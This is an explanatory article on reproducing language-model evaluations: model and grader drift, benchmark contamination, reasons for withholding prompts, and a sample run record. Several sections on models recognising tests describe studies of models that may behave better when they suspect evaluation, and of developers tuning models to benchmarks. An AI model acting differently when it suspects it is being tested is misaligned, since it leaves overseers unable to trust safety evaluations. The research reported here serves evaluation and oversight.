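| Programs, as the model wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs, without the extra text | 52% | 70% |

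A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the balanced prime test, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result fits it less well. If the March version still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84%.

The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and many are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded factors below 30, so their numbers were much harder to recognise as composite. The March version may have spotted the easy composites and guessed "prime" for everything else. In that case, the June version did get worse at this test, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

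The June version also tended to answer just "yes" or "no" when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. They argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, because a model can keep a capability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt.

On programming, the same outputs show a fall of 42 points if the scorer leaves in the extra text around the code, but a rise of 18 if the scorer removes it. The June version typically put three backticks before and after its code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Chen, Zaharia and Zou accepted that the code itself had improved. They still considered the change a problem because the prompt had asked for "the code only", and a program that passes the output straight to another program would break.

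Formatting also affected other results in the revised paper. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, mainly because the June version capitalised the first letter of the word inside the brackets. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the software often could not read the March version's replies.

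The study is stronger evidence that behaviour changed than that it got worse. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June. Without such a repeat test, a researcher can mistake ordinary variation between runs for an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this test as the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms.

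### When the grading service changes

A commercial service that scores model outputs can also change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) studied the Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Many researchers use it to measure how often language models produce toxic text. Its operators retrain it from time to time, sometimes without a clear announcement.

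Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts, with the Perspective API. In the scores published in 2020, 21,744 prompts were above the toxicity threshold. In February 2023 only 11,676 were, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

They then sent the service the saved outputs of 37 models from HELM, which had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is the least toxic) as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's `text-davinci-002` dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

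Researchers can also mix two versions of the grader in one result. Some studies reused the old published scores for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the models' continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when the current service scored both. They recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time, which is possible only if earlier researchers saved their outputs.

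### Old prompting techniques on new models

A prompting technique can lose its effect on a newer model even if nobody edits the prompt. In one of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's tests, the models had to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of their squared digits. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 points in March 2023 but by only 3.2 in June. For GPT-3.5, the effect went from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 20.6.

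Rudyk and colleagues compared older and newer models more systematically in their August 2026 replication. The table shows the average change in the number of programming tasks solved relative to a plain prompt, for the older model and then the newer one.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B → Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solved examples | +10.2% → +2.8% | −5.5% → +2.4% | +11.0% → +11.8% |
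| "Step by step" instruction | −1.2% → −2.0% | −3.2% → −1.3% | +10.0% → −3.8% |
| Correct and incorrect worked examples | +8.2% → +9.3% | −5.1% → +6.4% | +6.6% → +12.2% |
| Instruction to reason in code | −7.3% → −3.2% | +0.5% → −1.7% | +7.9% → −4.2% |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompting techniques age differently in each model family. They suggest that much of what elaborate prompts used to provide is now built into newer GPT models. The drop in the benefit from solved examples supports this, but GPT-4o still gained from seeing correct and incorrect solutions together. Each test also had only 195 tasks, and the drop from 10.2% to 2.8% amounts to only six tasks.

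They also repeated three of the original study's prompt types on GPT-4o and got lower scores with all three, by an average of 6.5 percentage points on the same 195 tasks. Their overall success rate varied by less than one point between three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. They had excluded tasks with cut-off replies, so their output limit isn't an obvious cause either. The replication doesn't establish the cause, but OpenAI may have changed the model, or OpenRouter, the service they used to access it, may have handled the requests differently.

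### New releases under the same question templates

Organisations sometimes quote a score from one release of a model as if it applied to the next. In July 2026, Fan and colleagues tested whether scores carry over between three successive releases from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, and averaged the scores over the same three templates.

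Between adjacent releases, scores moved by an average of 8.00 percentage points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. Individual changes ranged from 0.4 to 34.7 points. Fan and colleagues also recalculated the average, leaving out one benchmark or one model line at a time. It ranged from 6.36 points without BBQ, a test of social bias, to 9.43 points without Mistral, whose scores moved by only 3.7 points on average.

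For comparison, they simulated models whose true accuracy never changed, and sampling noise alone moved the scores by an average of 2.22 points. They present this comparison as descriptive, not as a significance test, because the simulation ignores that every model answered the same questions.

The question templates stayed the same, but each model's chat template surrounded them. The chat template or the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) changed in four of the eight steps between releases. The published scores changed by an average of 9.0 points in those steps, compared with 7.0 in the other four. Chat templates are therefore unlikely to explain most of the change in scores, although the two groups of steps also differ in other ways, such as model size.

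Some of the change may come from the scoring. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. One of the three templates prompted the model for reasoning, but the output limit was 64 tokens and the extractor took the last option letter it found. If the limit cut off a reply, the extractor could record a letter from the reasoning as the answer. Even a score of zero with this template would have lowered the average only to about 34% if the other two had held steady, so there must be another cause.

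### What identifiers and saved outputs preserve

A commit identifier is a code that Git, the software behind GitHub, calculates from a repository's contents and history. It lets anyone with a copy of the repository recover the template, extractor and settings as they were on a given day. Unlike a task version, it changes with every recorded edit, even a corrected spelling mistake, so it doesn't indicate whether two results are comparable. The two are useful together, and Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an earlier version of a task. A commit identifier does not preserve datasets or models that the code downloads from elsewhere, and it is useless if the authors delete the repository and nobody has a copy.

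A dated model name lets a researcher keep using one version for as long as the company offers it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI provided both. OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months at the time, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. A model name also doesn't specify everything that can affect the model's output. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface as in the chat window, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The chat window may add standing instructions or filters that researchers cannot see.

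Saved outputs remain useful after a model is no longer available. Pozzobon and colleagues used them to apply a new grader to old answers. Narayanan and Kapoor read the responses that Chen, Zaharia and Zou had released and noticed that GPT-4 listed the possible factors of a number without dividing by them. But saved outputs cannot show how the model would have answered a different prompt, and one set of outputs cannot show how much the model's answers varied between runs.

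The LM Evaluation Harness can save every output and its score if the user turns the option on. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for each test, so no one can tell from their files why Qwen2.5 scored low on TruthfulQA. Because the model's weights are public, another team can still run the model again and read the outputs.

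## What are the reasons for not publishing prompts?

Some teams have good reasons to keep part of a test private. Most of these reasons concern the test questions. They apply much less to the prompt template, settings and answer extractor, which a team can usually release separately.

### Published questions end up in training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which includes public repositories. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into the training data. The software that collects the text may copy a benchmark's files directly or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions can remain.

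The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four open base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model an ordinary few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer all matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

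Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. One of ERNIE's outputs repeated a misspelling from the original file. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

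The adjusted score is a lower limit, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so it got about 86% of those right. It may have solved them unaided, or seen them in training without reciting them in this experiment.

Releasing a file of finished prompts adds to the contamination problem because each prompt includes a test question. Releasing a template such as `Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:` does not, because it contains no questions or answers. Contamination is therefore a good reason to withhold a new set of questions but a poor reason to withhold a template. It hardly justifies withholding anything for GSM8K, whose questions have been public since 2021.

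### Tuning to a known test

A developer can also raise a score without using the test questions, by training on similar ones or on the expected answer format. A published template makes this easier, and some people have already tuned models to the separators in particular versions of the LM Evaluation Harness.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tests for such tuning with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Tuning would produce drops like these, but the modified tasks may also be harder.

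The researchers then checked whether Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that were in the test code of Terminal-Bench 4.0 but not in the instructions. An automatic judge found that it did so on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. The model could have guessed some of these rules. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden rules are the ranges of the four voices, for which music textbooks give conventional values. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying the old rule.

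Keeping prompts secret is a weak defence against developers tuning their models to an evaluation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google have tested multiple variants of their models on chatbot arenas, in ways that game the rankings. This happened even though arenas have no fixed template to tune to, since visitors write the prompts and vote on the answers. Scoring models with several templates should work better, because a model tuned to one template would gain less on the others.

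### Models that recognise a test

Publishing a safety test might also make it easier for models to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests, using transcripts drawn from a collection of 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ability without asking the models anything. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

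Neither result shows that publication is the cause. A test can look artificial to a model that has never seen it, and models also suspect tests built from unpublished material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which new models used simulated tools to continue 54,218 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The UK AI Security Institute also built a new test for Astra. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

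Withholding prompts therefore does not prevent a model from recognising a test, but publishing them could also let it recognise the test from memory. There is a reasonable case for keeping the scenarios of a behavioural test private while the test is in use. The same may apply to the grading rules, because a model could learn from them what the grader looks for.

### Hazardous and private prompts

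Prompts that test for biological or cyber misuse can contain technical details that would help someone cause harm. Other prompts are jailbreaks, designed to get past a model's refusals, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others.

OpenAI's Astra card describes a set of jailbreak prompts without printing them. Other models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier GPT models to refuse less often than Astra. Without the prompts, an outsider can't tell how much of Astra's advantage comes from their having been written against its predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to make training data, which partly guards against Astra having been tuned to the test.

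Some safety prompts come from users' conversations, so privacy is another reason to withhold them. But withholding prompts prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI explains that a score of 0.868 on hateful content was due to requests to translate offensive text, and that such requests don't violate its policies. OpenAI could discover this by investigating its own test, but an outsider without the prompts would have seen only a low score.

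Even when a prompt is dangerous to publish, the rules for scoring the response seldom are. The choice of scorer made a large difference in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, so readers would learn a lot about a safety score from the judge's instructions and threshold, which would give an attacker little help.

### Commercial value and the work of preparing a release

A company that sells an agent may not want competitors to copy its system prompt or scaffold. The concern is legitimate, but the scaffold can account for much of the score, as it did for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. If the scaffold is secret, the score is evidence about the product, and outsiders can't tell how much of the score is due to the model.

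Companies can run the model in open software instead. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, runs several tests in its open-source agent harness, Stirrup, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Companies can also publish their test software but withhold some of the tasks. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, has a public repository for its AutomationBench but keeps 657 tasks private.

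Academic teams more often lack time. Someone has to remove private file paths, check licences and write instructions, and a tidy repository usually helps a career less than another paper. But prompts are among the easiest things to release, since a template may be only a few lines long.

When a team skips this work, later researchers have to do it, often with less success. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AAAR-1.0 (EqInfer)* presents results on 1,049 questions in which a model must identify a missing equation in a research paper. The lab recovered one model's answers, those of Gemini Pro, from the deleted history of the benchmark's repository. The original team has not released the answers of the other models in its paper.

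### What partial disclosure lets outsiders check

Several arrangements fall between publishing everything and publishing only a score.

| What the team releases | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Template, settings and extractor, but not the questions | Whether the procedure is sensible, and how it works on other questions | The quality of the questions and the score itself |
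| Everything, but only to auditors | Auditors can inspect the questions and rerun the test | The auditors' skill and independence |
| Everything, after a delay | The full procedure, and the score if the model is still available | The score until then |
| A hash of the prompts | Whether the prompts changed, once the team reveals them | The content of the prompts until then |
| Outputs and the score for each question | The arithmetic, and some errors in extracting answers | What the model was asked, and whether the outputs are genuine |

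The last option can also leak the test, because models often repeat a question before answering it. Private questions can leak too, because testing a commercial model normally requires sending them to the company's servers. They stay private only if the company does not keep them or train on them.

How useful access is to auditors depends on how much time and information they get. According to the Astra card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned being tested.

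Delayed publication works best when new questions replace the old ones. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes "living benchmarks", which update their test sets constantly. Artificial Analysis does something similar with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It published 600 questions from the first version and removed them from the second.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If a team publishes the hash of its prompts before a test and the prompts themselves afterwards, readers can confirm that the prompts have not changed. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that a company could use the hash of a private benchmark to show improvement from one model to the next. Outsiders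 would know that the questions had stayed the same but not whether they were any good, and the paper calls results on private benchmarks "information-free in a vacuum".

**Random samples.** Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a way to check the quality of hidden questions. The owner first registers a hash of every question with several independent servers. Each hash includes a secret random string, so that nobody can identify a question by hashing guesses. A public network then produces a random number that neither the owner nor the auditors control, and this number determines which questions the owner must reveal. If each question has a probability *p* of selection and *k* questions are bad, then:

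```
P(the sample contains a bad question) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* = 0.1, the sample will include at least one bad question more than 99% of the time if there are 50 in the set, but only 10% of the time if there is one. The servers accept only one set of hashes under each agreed name, so that the owner can't secretly repeat the draw. In a set of 1,000 questions with ten bad ones, five secret attempts would raise the owner's chance of getting a clean sample from 35% to 88%.

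The method can't show that the owner registered the right set of questions. Each audit also makes about a tenth of the questions public, so the owner would eventually have to replace them.

### What developers and testers publish now

Artificial Analysis publishes its templates but keeps some questions private. Its methodology page includes its multiple-choice template, the patterns for extracting the answer letter and the instructions for several judges. Five of the nine tests in its main index are private and account for 60% of its weight. For one of them, AA-Briefcase, the page shows the agent's prompts with placeholders for the private tasks. CritPt, a physics test, uses a server run by its creators to grade answers, and labs and researchers must apply for access.

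OpenAI's practice varies by test. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it publishes the conversations and the grader's prompt, and Artificial Analysis runs the test from a fixed version of those files. This access is useful because a developer's own figures can be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, for example, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because the original runs had been misconfigured.

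By contrast, for its set of difficult safety conversations, the card describes where the prompts came from and reports the scores. It warns that results from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. Without access to these materials, outsiders can't tell which change affected a score.

Reports can also misstate settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "max effort". Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". Anyone planning a rerun can find the corrected setting in the dated changelog. Older reports from Meta and Mistral AI gave less detail, so Biderman and colleagues had to infer the ARC format from the scores.

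### Is one public template fair to every model?

Using a common template for all models prevents developers from searching for wording that makes their own models look better. Artificial Analysis follows this principle on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by leaving out the system prompts that the benchmark's creators use for certain models. But a common template can still favor some models over others.

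Li and colleagues measured how well models could tell whether a transcript was a test, and found that the result depended on the questions used. An earlier team had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues selected up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. They tried all 21,699 possible combinations on a fifth of the transcripts and checked the choice on the rest. The earlier team's questions worked about as well for GPT-5.4 as the ones selected for it, but they understated other models' ability by up to 0.08 AUROC.

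This procedure is a good compromise because every model gets the same pool of prompts and the same amount of searching. Ideally, the final scores would leave out the transcripts used in the search. Li and colleagues report scores on the full collection, which may make them slightly too high. If developers choose their own templates, a company that tries a thousand and reports the best has an advantage over a team that tries one. Readers can allow for this only if both disclose how many templates they tried and which questions they used to choose. A score from a developer's own template can show what a model achieves with expert prompting, but a ranking of models is more convincing when they share the same templates or the same search procedure.

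Using the same prompts does not guarantee the same test conditions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how Anthropic's safety filters affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt that the filters flagged, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. Testers could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8, so two teams with the same template could report different scores for "Claude Fable 5".

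## What should a repository contain so that others get the same number?

Several groups have published lists of what researchers should release with an evaluation. The lists largely agree on including the exact prompts, settings and model outputs, but differ on how much of the software to record and whether researchers may tune prompts for a particular model.

### Where the proposals agree and differ

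Drawing on three years of developing the LM Evaluation Harness, Biderman and colleagues recommend that researchers always share their exact prompts and model outputs, share the full evaluation code if possible, and disclose how much they tuned the prompts.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; last revised June 2026) sets out eight guidelines. It separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), and what belongs in the paper from what can go in supplementary material. Verma proposes a much more technical "run record", a structured file that describes everything from the model's weights to the graphics driver.

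Official guidance is newer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft and invited comments until March 31, 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and still linked to that first version. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote its advice for outside testers who run existing benchmarks.

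| Proposal | Prompts | Outputs | Model and software | Unusual feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Exact text, and how much tuning it had | Always | Code, decoding settings, answer extraction | No copying of scores from other papers unless the same code produced them |
| Baltes and colleagues | Full disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality | Logs of the interaction and the run | Model version, configuration and any customisation | An open model as a baseline |
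| Verma | Template and finished prompts, with hashes | Raw outputs and a score for each question | Model revision, engine, driver, GPU, number format, cache and more | Automatic rejection of incomplete records |
| International Network | Templates, and every change made while tuning | Full logs, including the judge's | Model version, provider, code commit, settings | Separate questions for tuning and for the final score |

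The clearest disagreement is about tuning prompts for each model. Biderman and colleagues write that researchers should not do it. The International Network wants the same scoring rules for every model but allows different prompts when testers want to find out what each model can do. Testers must then record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Biderman and colleagues' rule suits ranking models, but allowing different prompts is better when testing for a dangerous ability, because a poor prompt could hide it.

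As a rule of thumb, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. On GSM8K's test set, this would leave between 264 and 396 questions for the reported score. For a score of about 73%, the standard error would rise from 1.2 percentage points to between 2.2 and 2.7. Testers can instead tune on GSM8K's separate training questions.

Baltes and colleagues contrast their rule of full disclosure with Navarro and colleagues' guidelines for human–computer interaction research, which let authors choose which prompts to publish based on how central they are to the paper's claims. This sensibly saves time and space when a language model plays a small part in a study. A benchmark paper would still need to publish nearly all its prompts, because nearly every score depends directly on them.

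The extra technical detail in Verma's record is most useful for tracing a change in the output. Verma also describes a larger "replay bundle" for reproducing the exact text, which adds the order and grouping of requests, the cache history, random states and a copy of the software environment. A reader who only wants the same score within error rarely needs all of this.

When a model judges the answers, it needs its own documentation. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a reporting form for such judges that covers examples of all the final prompts, how the software processes the judge's output, and the cost of the evaluation.

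### A complete record for one run

This invented record describes a run of GSM8K with two few-shot examples. It consists of eight files:

```
template.txt      prompt template
examples.jsonl    two few-shot examples, in order
prompts.jsonl     all 1,319 finished prompts
run.yaml          model, engine and settings
extract.py        answer extractor
judge.txt         instructions for the judge
outputs.jsonl     all raw outputs
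analyse.py        calculation of the score
```

**The template and the finished prompt.** The template is the familiar `Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:`. With the examples, the robe question (again shortened by the dots) and the chat template, the finished prompt looks like this:

```
[marker that opens the user's turn]
Question: A box holds 4 red pens and twice as many blue pens. How many pens does it hold?
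Answer: 2 × 4 = 8 blue pens, and 4 + 8 = 12.
#### 12

Question: Tom had 9 apples and gave away 4. How many are left?
Answer: 9 − 4 = 5.
#### 5

Question: A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber … How many bolts in total does it take?
Answer:
[marker that closes the user's turn]
[marker that opens the model's turn]
```

The square brackets stand for the model's special markers, which the real file would contain character for character.

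**The settings.** The long hashes are shortened here.

```
date:            2026-12-01
dataset:         GSM8K test set, revision 51c0e7a, items 0 to 1318
model:           example-lab/example-8b, revision a93f20d
chat_template:   from the same revision, hash 7be1...
system_message:  none
engine:          vLLM 0.11.0, container 4d08...
hardware:        one H100 GPU, 80 GB
number_format:   16-bit (bf16)
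batching:        at most 64 sequences, prefix caching off
decoding:        temperature 0, seed 0, at most 1024 new tokens
stop:            end-of-turn marker, or "Question:"
judge:           example-judge-2026-09-15, temperature 0, at most 2048 new tokens
code:            commit c62b9e1
```

**The extractor.** It takes the last number that follows four hash signs and deletes any commas.

```python
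import re

def extract(output):
    found = re.findall(r"####\s*(-?[\d,]+(?:\.\d+)?)", output)
    return found[-1].replace(",", "") if found else None
```

The code specifies details that the description leaves open. For example, its pattern does not allow a dollar sign, so it finds no match in `#### $18`.

**The judge's instructions.** The judge sees only outputs in which the extractor found no number.

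```
Copy the final answer from the response below as a plain number,
without commas or units. Do not solve the problem or correct mistakes.
If the response gives no final answer, write NONE.
```

Response: {{output}}
```

A repository should contain the raw output file, with one response per line, and the analysis script that computes a score from the whole file.

```
{"id": 1, "output": "Half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3.\n#### 3",
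 "stopped_by": "end-of-turn marker", "reference": "3", "judge_reply": null}
```

```python
import json
from extract import extract

rows = [json.loads(line) for line in open("outputs.jsonl")]
assert len(rows) == 1319

def correct(row):
    answer = extract(row["output"]) or row["judge_reply"]
    return answer == row["reference"]

print(sum(correct(row) for row in rows) / len(rows))
```

The `assert` line stops the calculation if any response is missing. The last line divides by all 1,319 questions, so an unreadable answer counts as wrong, unlike in CTI-Bench.

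The items serve different aims of a rerun:

| Item | Aim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Same conclusion | Others can use it with new questions or compare it with other templates |
| Few-shot examples, in order | Same text, same score | Reordering five examples moved one model's score by up to 34 points |
| Finished prompts | Same text, same score | They fix the text that enters the engine |
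| Chat-template version | Same text, same score | Others can format further questions in the same way |
| Model revision | All three | Other weights may behave differently |
| Decoding settings and stop rule | Same text, same score | A short output limit can reduce a high score to almost zero |
| Engine, hardware and batching | Mainly the same text | They affect rounding, though an engine's defaults can also change the score |
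| Extractor and judge's instructions | Same score | They decide which outputs count as correct |
| Raw outputs | All three | Others can compare the text, rescore it and test the conclusion |
| Analysis script | Same score, same conclusion | It contains the rules for missing answers, averaging and comparisons |

### Why the finished prompt is worth more than a description

The phrase "two-shot, with the chat template" describes this prompt and many others. The two examples could be in a single message, as they are here, or in earlier turns of a conversation, as in the vLLM command for Llama 3.1.

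A template with empty slots helps, but the reader still has to insert the questions, join the examples with the right separators and apply the right version of the chat template. The space that the LM Evaluation Harness inserts after "Answer:" is easy to lose in the process. If the repository contains the finished prompts, the reader can use them directly, or build the prompts independently and compare the two files. This comparison can expose mistakes before the reader pays for any model calls.

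The finished prompts do not include what the inference engine adds later, such as the extra start token that Ollama inserted. Anyone who needs an exact replay should also save the token IDs the model received. The template is still necessary for new questions, and it may be all a team can publish if the test set is private.

### Raw outputs as a safeguard

A repository should contain the model's whole responses, so that anyone can find extraction errors and apply a better extractor, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. In the robe example, the last-number rule extracted `1` from a correct answer. If a team saves only that `1` and a score of 0, nobody can later discover the error without running the model again.

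Saved raw outputs can let researchers repeat some analyses after a provider withdraws a model. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) finished testing eight open models through a commercial service on June 11, 2026, and the provider withdrew four of them on July 15. By August the original study could no longer be run on that service, but Sarkar could still repeat several of the analyses from 293 saved raw outputs. Sarkar had to leave one model, gpt-oss:20b, out of an analysis of how the outputs differed because the option to save outputs came too late for that model.

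A useful archive includes failures as well as answers. Anyone who opened SecEval's raw outputs for GPT-5.4 would have seen that they were error messages. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of judge models, has an unusually thorough release, which includes responses that the software could not parse, a record of retries, the date of each call and, where available, the model version that the provider returned. A separate log lists changes to model names, parsing and data cleaning. The paper warns that these details may still not identify the exact model the provider was running.

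The same release lets readers regenerate its figures without calling a model, because it includes the plotting scripts and the tables of plotted numbers. A reader can check a plotted value in the tables and then trace it back to the raw outputs.

Saved measurements can also support new research. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often models behaved in particular ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and compared these rates with the models' predictions. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its actual behaviour. The same model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar released their code and measurements so that others could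 test future claims in the same way. Someone with a new prediction method can compare its predictions with the measured rates without repeating the nine evaluations.

### Why the analysis code belongs in the release

People can reach different conclusions from the same outputs. Sarkar's study asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated each request two to five times, and ranked the models by how well their lists agreed. Sarkar then audited the study and found that only one of seven claims and assumptions remained strongly supported, namely that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model.

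Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one round, with different time budgets, and had to decide which round to use when combining the results.

| Rule for prompts tested more than once | Cases in which every repeat gave the same list |
|---|---|
| Prefer the round with the larger budget | 35 of 127 (27.6%) |
| Prefer the earliest round | 26 of 127 (20.5%) |

The choice changed the results of four of the eight models. Both rules are reasonable, but Sarkar had at first used the second without recording it. Sarkar's first comparison of the rules was also wrong. It replaced one model's results instead of applying each rule to the whole table, so it appeared that only one model was affected and that the overall figure moved by four points. A script that runs the comparison is therefore better evidence than a sentence saying the choice made little difference.

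Another problem was that a program's help text gave the wrong units for a tolerance. The study checked how many repeats it took for the average length of a model's list to settle within a tolerance of 0.05. The help text described this as relative, meaning 5% of the average, but the code used 0.05 items, which is much stricter for lists that averaged between 5 and 18 items. A reader with the help text but not the code would have assumed the wrong rule. The average settled before the last repeat in 80 of 98 cases under the rule in the help text, but in only 50 under the rule in the code.

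The software that sent the requests also timed out after 60 seconds and recorded slow responses as connection failures. Sarkar withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the study that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were structurally inaccessible, because the time limit was a likely cause of the failures. This could not be confirmed because the models had been retired.

This is one small study of a specialised task, so it does not show how common such problems are. Releasing the code would not have settled the top of the ranking, which was uncertain mainly because one of the two leading models had results for only three prompts. But the merging and tolerance problems were visible in existing files, so anyone with the outputs and scripts could have found them.

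### Harnesses that write the record

Software can produce much of this documentation automatically. *JudgeArena* (2026) presents a harness for running evaluations with judge models. For every run, the harness saves a file with the exact command, the code commit, the software dependencies, and the value of each main setting, including those left at the default, since defaults may change in the next version. The file also contains hashes of the judge's prompts and of the list of sampled questions. Nobody can recover a prompt from its hash, so the repository must also include the prompt's text.

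EvalEval found that the maximum output length and the decoding settings were the details most often missing. A harness needs both to run a test, so it could easily save them.

Shared harnesses also make prompts and scoring more uniform. According to Biderman and colleagues, naming a task and the version of the LM Evaluation Harness has become a de facto reporting standard. The International Network recommends shared software such as Inspect or Moonshot, partly because custom code is more likely to contain errors. But a poor choice in a popular harness affects everyone who uses it, as happened in 2023 when MMLU scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard came out low.

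Even with a harness, releasing the task file is safer than citing its version. Biderman and colleagues print two task files for MMLU that have the same prompt and the same version number, 0.0, but differ in one line. In one, the software compares the probabilities of the answer letters, and in the other it compares those of the full answers. Mixtral-8x7B scored 67.1% with letters and 59.7% with full answers.

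### Costs, and evidence that the standards work

Recording a setting takes almost no computing time, as Verma points out, whereas forcing an engine to use fixed batches or no cache can slow it down. Logs for a benchmark like GSM8K also need little storage. Verma's outputs averaged about 290 tokens, so all the prompts and outputs in the example would probably fit in a few megabytes. Long agent runs produce far more data, and their logs may contain private information that someone has to remove.

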